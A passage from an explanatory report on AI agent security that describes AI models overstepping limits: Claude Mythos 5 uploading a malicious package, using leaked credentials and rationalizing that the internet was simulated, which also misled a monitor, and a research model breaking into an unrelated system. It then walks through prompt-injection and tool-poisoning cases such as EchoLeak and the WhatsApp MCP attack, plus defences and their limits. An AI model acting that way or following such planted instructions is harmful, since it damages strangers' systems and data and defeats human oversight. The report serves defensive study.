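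Claude Mythos 5's actions are harder to excuse. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably scanners run by security companies, installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a company's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was simulated.

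Researchers added signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Another measure suggests that its belief hadn't changed much, so the steady 45% may not mean that it acts regardless of what it believes. When researchers asked directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17% of replays with the added signs and 10% without them, a difference within the margin of error.

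Stronger evidence changed Mythos 5's behaviour. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. It seemed to need near-certainty that its target was real before it would stop. In one exchange, it put the chance at 5%. That should be enough to stop when the action could compromise strangers' computers and the only gain is success in an exercise.

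When researchers asked why it was proceeding despite that 5%, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In 56% of similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm and insisted that the environment was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Here the intention seems to have shaped the belief, reversing the order in the attack chain. Other results support this interpretation. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers, but this fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence alone judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while Mythos 5 clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions during the original run.

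Bratman's point about commitment fits this case well. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context. When the model had taken three more turns since reading the reminder, it stopped in only 40%, because its own recent activity influenced it more than the instruction did.

The stated belief also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a second model that reviews an agent's work afterward. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. A scheme that relies on an agent's justification could fail in the same way.

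In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target shut down. The model backed off in every replay when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, but never when the statement was that the target was simulated. When they gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target, even though the evidence and the model's training were unchanged.

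Tests of Anthropic's later models suggest that training can change both what a model believes about its situation and how it acts on that belief. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do serious harm when they reached that conclusion. Because the exercise really was a simulation, it is difficult to predict from these results what the models would do on a real network.

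This kind of behaviour can occur without a misconfigured connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorized actions there.

### Attackers who posed as security testers

In the other case, people lied to the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude then carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

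The false belief is a more convincing explanation here. Security firms break into their clients' systems with permission, so much of what Claude did would have been acceptable if the story had been true. Anthropic calls the role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. But the report describes no tests without the story, so it doesn't establish how much of the work Claude would have refused.

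The attackers also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. An agent checking one password may have had no belief, true or false, about the whole operation. The harmful plan existed mainly in the operators' minds and in the software that coordinated the tasks, so inspecting any single agent could reveal no harmful intention.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests where the user was the attacker. Persuading Claude Sonnet 4.5 to carry out a harmful task worked in 27.2% of attempts, while building the task from individually harmless tool calls worked in 73.3%. Attackers had up to 20 turns when splitting the task but only 7 when using persuasion, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

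The espionage case also falls outside Shi and colleagues' definition of a chained failure, because the attackers were the users and their false story carried the highest trust label. Labels can distinguish a user from a stranger, but establishing that the user has the right to attack someone else's network requires evidence from its owner. Opus 4.7 answered that it had no such permission as soon as researchers asked who had granted it. A model that checked for this permission before attacking would probably be harder to fool with a job title.

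## Attack chains recorded in deployed systems

The espionage campaign had real victims, but the attackers were running Claude themselves. Researchers carried out most of the publicly recorded attacks that turn someone else's agent against its user, targeting commercial products and publishing what worked. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) collected 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and reported that at least 21 passed through four or more stages of a seven-stage model.

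### The seven stages

In computer security, a kill chain is the series of steps in an attack, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to "promptware," their name for prompts that work like malicious software. The last column of this table describes their stages in the terms of Shi and colleagues' model.

| Stage | What happens | Belief, intention or permission |
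|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the agent's context | None yet, since the agent may dismiss the text |
| Privilege escalation | The model becomes willing to do something it would normally refuse | A false belief about its role or authority, or a change in what it will plan |
| Reconnaissance | The agent looks for useful files, tools and accounts | Beliefs, often true, about what it can do |
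| Persistence | The hostile text stays where the agent will read it again | A belief that can return in later sessions |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new orders from the attacker | New beliefs and intentions during the attack |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or people | One agent's action becomes another's input, or the agent's permissions let it control other applications |
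| Actions on objective | Data leaks, money moves or hostile code runs | The harmful action |

Attackers can skip or combine stages, although command and control requires persistence. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) maps the stages to the parts of an injected prompt and finds that they don't correspond one to one.

"Privilege escalation" usually means gaining access rights, but Brodt and colleagues use it to describe whether the LLM will act, which makes the name misleading. None of their seven stages represents the moment when software permits or blocks an action. Permissions matter mainly in the last two stages, where they help determine how far the attack can spread and how much damage it can do. Shi and colleagues' model better explains why the same email empties one company's account but only triggers an approval request at another.

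The number of stages is also a poor measure of harm. The email about the supplier's new bank account needs no jailbreak, reconnaissance or command channel. If the accounts assistant paid the thief at once, the attack would have only two stages, initial access and the final action.

### Persistence and spread

The seven-stage model better describes attacks that continue after the first harmful action. Shi and colleagues' four statements follow one agent from a hostile message to a failure. In an October 2024 demonstration, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to plant an entry in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In later conversations, the entry led ChatGPT to check a GitHub page for new commands, and the attack could then leak the user's data. The four statements would fit each conversation, but they don't cover the attacker's ability to change the goal afterwards.

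They also miss how attacks spread between agents. In a March 2024 demonstration known as Morris II, a hostile email led an email assistant to copy the hostile prompt, along with private data, into the messages it drafted. According to Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an article also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, the user then sent those drafts, exposing the recipients' assistants to the same prompt. The copies came from a real person's account, so a trust label based only on the sender would probably be higher for them than for the original.

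Some attacks persist without depending on what the agent believes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include access tokens and software update channels among the places where an attack can persist. In two of Brodt and colleagues' cases, a web page led an agent to install ordinary malware, which then kept its own connection to the attacker. Correcting the agent's beliefs at that point would not stop the attack, because the attacker no longer needs the agent.

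### What the count can show

Brodt and colleagues give three different totals for cases with four or more stages. The abstract has "at least twenty-one," the introduction has "at least fifteen," and the summary table adds up to 22, with 13 cases at four stages and nine at five, the maximum. The 15 matches the table's subtotal for 2025 and January 2026. In their detailed table, persistence appears in 17 cases and lateral movement in 11, but command and control appears in only two and reconnaissance in one.

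The paper calls the cases "prominent" and "popular" but gives no rule for how its authors found or chose them. Twelve of the 36 are Rehberger's work. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, co-wrote three others, all of which reached five stages. Specialists can reasonably include their own research, but the totals then depend heavily on what a few people decided to test.

The scoring is also generous about persistence. Hostile text counts as persistent if it stays somewhere the agent might find it later, such as a mailbox or a chat channel, even if the attack needs to work only once. Five cases reach four stages only because of this kind of persistence, and excluding them lowers the total from 22 to 17.

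None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that. Attacks probably became more elaborate, since products gained memory and tools over the same period. But three cases are too few for a reliable baseline, and researchers have more reason to publish an elaborate attack than a simple one.

This count does not measure how often attacks happen or succeed. That would require the number of attempts, including failures, and the number of agents exposed to them. A laboratory demonstration and an attack on thousands of people each count once.

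### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the five cases that reach four stages only because the hostile text stayed where the agent could find it. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organization's email, files and chats. Aim Security, the firm that found the flaw, showed that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

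The email stayed in the employee's mailbox until a question led Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and put sensitive information from its context into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacted the address automatically, so the data left without the employee clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, explains that the data went out through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact.

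Copilot falsely believed that the stranger's instructions were part of answering the employee, and it intended to write an answer containing the secret. Its permission to read the employee's material and the browser's permission to load content from approved Microsoft addresses made the attack possible.

Copilot leaked the data by displaying its answer, without calling a tool to send it, so a check that looked only at tool calls would have missed the leak. Shi and colleagues' rule would work here only if a developer treated displaying an answer as a high-risk action, at least when the answer contains a web address.

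Ravia proposes a different boundary. He defines an "LLM scope violation" as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Blocking such violations would have stopped EchoLeak. But employees often want a model to combine information from outside and inside the company, for example to check a customer's complaint against company records, so software would have to distinguish an employee's request to do this from an outsider's.

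Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public disclosure followed in June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack.

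### A false fact about WhatsApp

EchoLeak depended on Copilot obeying a stranger's instructions. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an April 2025 demonstration in which the attacker also gave the agent a false reason to comply. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and was connected to a trusted MCP server for sending and reading WhatsApp messages. It was also connected to the attacker's MCP server, which offered a tool for fetching a fact of the day.

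The user approved the harmless-looking tool. The next time the attacker's server started, it supplied a new description of the tool, and Cursor did not alert the user to the change. The new description contained a false claim that WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number and include recent chat history to verify the user's identity. When the user asked the agent to send a message, it sent the message and the chat history to the attacker's number.

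The agent had a false belief about how WhatsApp worked and intended to send a message in the way this belief seemed to require. It had permission because the user had connected it to WhatsApp. The user also had to confirm the message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the beginning of the text. Clicking "confirm" met the software's requirement, but the user had not knowingly authorized the release of their chat history.

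The agent never called the attacker's tool and only read its description, so isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped. A record of the tool calls would have pointed to the trusted WhatsApp server.

In a second experiment, the researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message instead of using a hostile server. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This version was slightly harder to get working. The researchers suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because of their training.

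Invariant Labs reported no fix from a vendor. It urged users to be careful about which servers they connect, and promoted its own scanner and security product. Requiring fresh approval whenever a description changes would be a partial remedy. More than a year later, The Hacker News (2026) reported that changed descriptions could still take effect without further review in systems that lacked this requirement.

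### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes four disclosures about agents that separate teams made within about ten days in July 2026. One, from Manifold Security, concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold found that another browser extension could forge a user's click to start any of nine preset tasks. TechRadar reports that these included reading Gmail and changing sales records in Salesforce. The attacker first needed a rogue extension in the user's browser that could run code on Claude's website.

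The false belief was that the user had asked for the task. The attacker didn't need hostile text to create this belief, because the extension's software accepted the forged click as genuine. This is a problem for Shi and colleagues' approach, which relies on software to label sources. Here the software would have labeled the attacker's request as coming from the user, the most trusted source.

The intention was to carry out the preset task, and the permission came from the user's access to Gmail and other services. By default, the user had to approve the task, but switching on "Act without asking" removed that protection. TechRadar reports that the flaw's severity score rose from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10 in that mode.

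The flaw was only partly fixed when it was disclosed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May, in response to an earlier flaw, Anthropic had restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks instead of letting them supply any prompt. This limited what a forged request could do but didn't stop requests from being forged. Manifold confirmed on July 7 that the attack still worked in the current version. In *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Arntz advised people to consider disabling the assistant on computers with sensitive mail or documents until Anthropic released a fuller fix.

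Another July disclosure, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), tested whether one email could make a personal agent store a false fact or preference, hide this from the user and behave differently later. Concealment helps the attack last longer, because a user who sees the false entry can delete it. The benchmark had 108 cases and used real email software. Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, reports that even a model trained to ignore outside instructions stored the false information in 49% of cases. That figure covers only storage, not whether the model later acted on the information.

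### Attacks on real victims

EchoLeak, the WhatsApp attack, the Claude for Chrome attack and the GitHub leak were all demonstrations by researchers. Brodt and colleagues' table does not separate demonstrations from attacks on real victims. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real financial loss from promptware, but Freysa was a public game that invited people to try, and the winner succeeded on the 482nd attempt.

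Brodt and colleagues also mention the theft of cryptocurrency from a trading agent called AIXBT, though it is not among their 36 cases. One of the news reports they cite attributes the theft to unauthorized access to the agent's dashboard. If so, it was closer to an account compromise than to an attack on the agent's beliefs.

By 2026, there was much better evidence that criminals were trying to attack agents. In April, Google and Forcepoint both reported hostile instructions on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google drew on a collection of 2–3 billion crawled pages per month. In July, the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). These findings establish that people have planted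 hostile instructions, but not that any agent has sent a payment as a result.

Criminals have also begun selling tools for indirect prompt injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security firm Proofpoint found them for sale by subscription on closed criminal forums. This suggests that some sellers expect the attacks to work, though criminals also sell each other products that don't work.

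Malicious agent tools are another possible route. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET identified thousands of malicious instances and tens of thousands of suspicious ones in the first half of 2026. Some of these may not involve the kind of attack chain Shi and colleagues describe, because a tool that steals files as soon as someone installs it doesn't have to deceive the agent.

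Microsoft (2026) makes the most direct claim about attacks on working agents. It wrote in June that poisoned tool descriptions, the technique behind the WhatsApp demonstration, had been "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents." In its detailed example, a finance team's invoice agent leaks unpaid invoices after the description of a supplier's tool changes. The Hacker News notes that Microsoft constructed this example to illustrate the pattern and was not reporting on a named victim.

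The evidence of attempts is therefore much stronger than that of completed attacks on people who had not agreed to a test. This may be partly because successful attacks are hard to notice. Aim's researchers could also stop Copilot from citing the hostile email, so an employee might have seen an ordinary answer with no sign of where the data had gone.

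## Checking information before the agent relies on it

EchoLeak, the GitHub leak and the WhatsApp attack all began when an agent read hostile text. Defences at the start of the attack chain act on such text before it can become a belief. They can screen out suspicious messages, mark where text came from, strip commands from it, scan tool descriptions, or compare new memories with old ones.

### Screening and marking incoming text

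A screening classifier is a model, often a small one, that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injected instruction. If the score is too high, the software keeps the text from the agent. With source marking, the agent still reads all the text. In one version, called spotlighting, the software puts markers around outside text or changes its form so that the agent's model can tell it from instructions.

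*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) compares both methods with its own system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The standard attack plants an instruction in text that a tool returns. The figures are averages over the four task areas and three models, which are all small or old by current standards.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
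|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 54.0% | 41.7% |
| Source marking | 28.3% | 52.8% | 40.3% |
| Screening classifier | 6.0% | 33.2% | 23.0% |
| Rewriting plus a check on actions | 0% | 52.2% | 47.4% |

The classifier stopped most attacks but also much of the agent's ordinary work. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites a similar result for GPT-4o, where a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. Part of the problem is that few defences act on single passages or anything smaller. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences and found only six that do. A classifier that rejects an email because of one sentence also keeps the rest of the email from the agent.

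Marking had almost no benefit, though it also had almost no drawbacks. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they tested markers on GPT-4o-mini. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models can rely more on how a passage sounds than on its tag. A label may still be useful if software acts on it, for example to authorize or block an action.

### Removing commands from text

Rewriting is meant to remove only the hostile part of a text. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, trained a model to identify the tokens that give instructions to an AI system, so that software can delete only those. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, instead score how well each sentence fits the user's request and the surrounding text, then cut the sentences that don't fit, along with closely related ones.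 They report attack success rates near zero.

Lim and colleagues' rewriting step edits text before the agent reads it, using fixed rules and no language model. It first removes text formatted to look like part of the conversation. It then replaces three kinds of text with a placeholder: passages inside the markers that the benchmark's standard attack uses, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account number.

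The zero in the table comes more from the system's check on where each message or payment is going than from rewriting. On Qwen3-8B, the model on which the two parts were tested separately, that check blocked every attack even without rewriting. Rewriting mostly helped the agent finish its work. It raised the share of tasks completed under attack by about 10 percentage points in both Slack and travel, because an agent that has read a planted command may keep trying to carry it out even while the check blocks each attempt.

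Lim and colleagues let a second model overturn some refusals, and when the task was to pay a bill, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account. Rewriting also prevented this kind of mistake, because the software identified the account number as coming from removed text and left the refusal in place without consulting the second model.

These results somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because one rule matches the benchmark's own attack format and the researchers used four test cases to develop the rules on addresses and changed accounts. On two new sets of 144 banking cases, the attack success rates against the full system were 1.4% and 0%.

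### Scanning tool descriptions

Before an agent starts work, a scanner can check the tool descriptions that an MCP server advertises. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on 1,907 sessions, using its ten sets of pattern rules but not its optional language-model analysis. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its flags were essentially no help in telling them apart. It missed hostile instructions in unfamiliar wording. It also missed changes to a server's code, which don't appear in the tool descriptions.

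*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a much better result for a different detector, which caught 367 of 491 poisoned samples (74.7%). But one of the detector's most frequent warnings was that a tool could write files, which is true of many harmless tools. The detection rate covers only poisoned samples, so it doesn't measure how many harmless tools the detector would also flag.

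Tool descriptions can be rewritten too. In *VIGIL* (2026), a language model reduces each one to a factual account of what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The model must delete any sentence that contains a command, a recommendation or an obligation. This rule would probably have removed the false claim that WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number, but it would also remove a genuine warning never to run a tool on live data. Any check of descriptions has to run again whenever one changes, as the WhatsApp attack showed.

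### Comparing new memories with old ones

A false memory can do harm weeks after the agent stores it, so some defences check each new record before storing it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on ten models and 1,227 cases. In each case, the agent received planted material in one exchange and a related request in a later one. The researchers measured how often the agent responded as the attacker wanted.

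There were three kinds of cases. In direct cases, a single record was false. In spread-out cases, several records each looked plausible and caused harm only when combined. In dormant cases, a record had no effect until a particular situation arose.

| Defence | Direct | Spread out | Dormant | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
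| Prompt Guard, a screening classifier | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 93.3% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Combination of several defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated direct corruption and reduced accuracy by less than one point. It was less effective against the other two kinds because it is applied when a record is stored, and the record may not contain anything wrong yet. Favouring reliable sources did little against a single false record but helped considerably against attacks spread across multiple records, which work only if the agent retrieves several of those records together.

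Another method, A-MemGuard, checks a memory when the agent retrieves it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), it retrieves related memories, compares the reasoning that each leads to, and treats disagreement as a warning. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that this can't work for memories that store plain facts, because they offer no reasoning to compare. That objection would apply to a stored supplier's account number, for example.

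Bhowmik measured how memory defences affect token use and accuracy when nobody is attacking, using long everyday conversations and a small Google model. Four defences together increased token use by 4.5%, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points. But a filter that judged memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 of these removals found a good reason for only two. The agent usually answered correctly anyway, but an accounts assistant might make a mistake if the missing memory were a spending limit.

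### Auditable belief updates

Most of these defences produce little more than a verdict. Some memory filters also keep a log, such as the one in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which records a trust score and the reasons for each rejection. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) goes further, proposing that the agent keep its beliefs in a structured record outside the language model and that no belief change without passing a check.

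Each belief has five fields: its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and how easily it can be manipulated. Updating a belief takes three steps.

1. **Propose.** A language model extracts the claim from the incoming message, with the supporting evidence and the change it would make.
2. **Verify.** Software checks senders, timestamps and signatures, and traces each source to its origin. Five pages that repeat one press release count as one source.
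3. **Commit.** The software accepts the update, accepts a smaller change, holds it for verification or rejects it, and records why.

Before an agent accepts an update to its beliefs, the system must check whether reliable evidence supports the update, whether the sources are independent, whether it relies on pressure such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and whether it should be allowed to spread to memory and to other agents. The system should also record which source changed a belief so that a developer can trace the change later.

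The check for pressure uses a simple formula. If *e* is the strength of the verified evidence and *s* the reliability of the source, the quality of the support is

*q* = α*e* + β*s*, where α + β = 1 and α > β,

so evidence counts for more than reputation. The mismatch score is then

*m* = (1 − *q*) × max(*r*₁, *r*₂),

where *r*₁ measures pressure in the message and *r*₂ measures signs that several sources are coordinating. An urgent message with weak support scores high. A calm, routine message from a single sender scores close to zero however weak its support, so a separate minimum standard for evidence has to catch it.

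In the most informative test, a GPT-4o-mini agent received misleading material over four rounds. Without a defence, it accepted 74 of 240 unsafe updates. A list of verified sources reduced this to 24, and the full system reduced it to zero without blocking any of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When Li and colleagues removed the checks for shared origins and for small changes that add up, the number of unsafe updates accepted returned to 74. They had matched the safe and unsafe cases on evidence and declared reliability, so the other checks had little basis for telling them apart. The test therefore shows that the two removed checks handle the problems they were designed for.

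Other results are weaker. On 400 attacks involving tools and memory, the system reduced the attack success rate from 6.5% to zero, but so did a plain list of trusted tools. On deceptive requests that combined images and text, a stricter setting reduced unsafe responses from 6.7% to 1.8% but raised false alarms from 3.0% to 18.7%. Li and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave forged source records and adaptive settings to future work.

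### Why these checks can't be enough

Attackers can read about a defence and change their approach. Published filters have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against the fixed attacks used in most tests.

Hostile text also doesn't have to look hostile. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the email assistant already had authority to act or made an ordinary request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, the classifier that did fairly well in *MemPoison*, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing. The test is harsh because whether such a claim is false depends on what the user has authorized, and the classifiers saw only the email. But any filter that reads only incoming text lacks the same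 information.

Even a filter that could check facts would miss some attacks, since Hu and colleagues showed that a true sentence can mislead a model.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize the problem by considering two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, a claim is genuine and the agent should act on it. In the other, an attacker has invented the claim. Because the agent can't tell the situations apart, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent fails to do legitimate work with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

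The proof doesn't establish that such pairs exist in any particular system. Checking a signature, asking the user or consulting outside records can distinguish the two situations, though Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to find claims that the available checks don't cover. The argument also applies beyond beliefs, since a later check on the agent's actions faces the same trade-off if it has only the same information.

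### What filtering still achieves

A filter can be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary open-weight model, to summarize emails and report anything suspicious, it flagged 89.8% of 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. Anyone can copy these attacks, so blocking them stops many low-effort attempts.

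Filtering also makes the remaining attacks harder. In *MemPoison*, an attacker could avoid notice by spreading a falsehood over several records, but the agent then had to retrieve all of them for the attack to work. Averaged across the storage checks, 38.6% of these attacks got into memory but failed at retrieval.

According to *The Devil is in the Context*, defences that track where information came from still need a classifier's judgment when the attacker is an insider or the source is mislabelled.

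### The email about the new bank account

The fraudulent email to the accounts assistant is a hard case for almost all of these defences, because it reads like routine business from a real supplier.

A screening classifier would probably pass the supplier's email, since even the best defence Dash and colleagues tested missed most text of that kind. General rewriting wouldn't help because the email contains no instruction to remove. A scanner of tool descriptions wouldn't check the email, and a source label would correctly name the supplier. Wang and colleagues tested a closely related attack, in which the agent calls the right tool with a fraudulent value such as an account number, and the defences they tried barely helped.

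Lim and colleagues wrote their system's rule about changed accounts for this kind of claim, so the rule should catch it. The assistant would never see the new number and would pay the account on file. It would also pay the old account if the supplier really had changed banks.

A consistency check should also detect the change if it compares the new number with the old one. But the check might have only the assistant's summary to work from, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) warns that such a summary can hide where a claim came from.

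The effect of the auditable record is harder to predict. The email applies no pressure, so its mismatch score would be low, and the sender's details are genuine. The outcome would depend on whether the software accepted one email as enough evidence to change a bank account. If it did, the record would at least link the new account number to that email. When the supplier reported the break-in, the company could then find and correct the assistant's note before the next payment.

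Any check that flags the new account number will also flag every legitimate change of bank. To tell a fraudulent change from a legitimate one, somebody has to phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

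## Checking whether a planned action serves the user

Even if a false account number gets past every filter, the agent must plan a payment before any money moves, and software can examine that plan before it is carried out. Defences at this stage compare the planned action with what the agent's user or owner wanted. They need a definition of an action that serves the user, and two papers from 2026 propose one.

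### Four conditions for a secure action

The same action can be legitimate or an attack depending on its context, such as whether the instruction to delete a file came from the user or from a web page. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (March 2026) therefore evaluates each action in context and sets four conditions that must all hold. Its main example is an agent that finds recipes and orders the ingredients.

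| Property | What it requires | A violation by the cooking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The request is permissible, and the run as a whole still serves it | It adds a new skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends one |
| Action alignment | Each individual action serves the request | It records conversation through the microphone while suggesting recipes |
| Source authorization | Instructions come from authenticated sources | It pays with a particular card because the recipe page told it to |
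| Data isolation | Information goes only where its source may send it | It mentions one user's grocery budget to another user |

To check these conditions, software would have to determine which inputs acted as instructions, where they came from and what objective each action serves. The framework assigns each question to an "oracle," a function assumed to return the correct answer, and treats real defences as at best approximations of these oracles.

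The formal definition has a flaw. Let H(a, T, o) = 1 mean that action a, given the run so far T, serves the user's objective o. Action alignment requires H = 1. Source authorization requires, for every source s of an instruction behind the action, that

s is authenticated, or H(a, T, o) = 1.

The second alternative lets a user tell the agent to follow a stranger's recipe. But action alignment already requires H = 1, so the source condition holds whenever the action condition does and is therefore redundant. In the card example, the paper says that paying with the card serves the shopping task and that the only violation is that a website chose the card. The formula therefore allows a payment that the paper's text counts as a breach.

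### The comparison with a compiler

The formula would work with a narrower exception for outside instructions. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, let an agent follow such instructions only within the scope the user has delegated. For example, a request to follow a recipe would cover the oven temperature but not which payment card to use.

Their broader proposal treats an agent as a kind of compiler. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source code prescribes, and CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has a mathematical proof of this. An agent similarly translates a request into a plan, then tool calls, then operations on a computer. Qu and colleagues call the corresponding guarantee intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four parts:

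- Instruction Integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data Flow Integrity: sensitive data reaches only authorized destinations.
- Tool Integrity: each tool does only what it declares.
- Judgment Integrity: irrelevant text doesn't sway the agent's decisions.

Tool Integrity covers a risk that the March framework does not. A plan can be exactly what the user wanted and still cause harm if, for example, an image-generation tool secretly copies the user's login keys. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 agent add-ons that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

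Judgment Integrity has a formal definition. If q is the request, d the data the agent must read and J its decision, then

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for any added text δ that doesn't change the correct answer. For example, an agent reviewing a scientific paper should give it the same score whether or not the paper boasts that experts admire it.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are sufficient because an agent only reasons, constructs actions and executes them, and the properties protect all three. But it is unclear whether Judgment Integrity covers a false fact. If the correct answer is what a careful reader would conclude from the text, the email about the supplier's new bank account can change that answer, and the property doesn't apply. If the correct answer is whatever is true in the world, the agent must ignore the thief's email but act on an identical genuine one. Compiler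 correctness doesn't resolve this, because a correctly compiled payroll program will still pay the wrong person if its list of account numbers is wrong.

None of the 11 existing defences that Qu and colleagues assessed covers all four properties. The systems with the strongest guarantees put fixed limits on tool calls but leave the agent's judgment unprotected.

### Training a model to ignore embedded commands

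Developers can try to build Instruction Integrity into the model itself. They plant commands in the data for a practice task and train the model to continue the task despite them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took when the data was clean. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without also doing the attacker's.

A model's resistance to attack depends heavily on the attacks used to train it. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model on strong attacks found by automated search, then tested it against three adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour. The most successful attack worked in 13.3% of cases, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model trained only on weak attacks.

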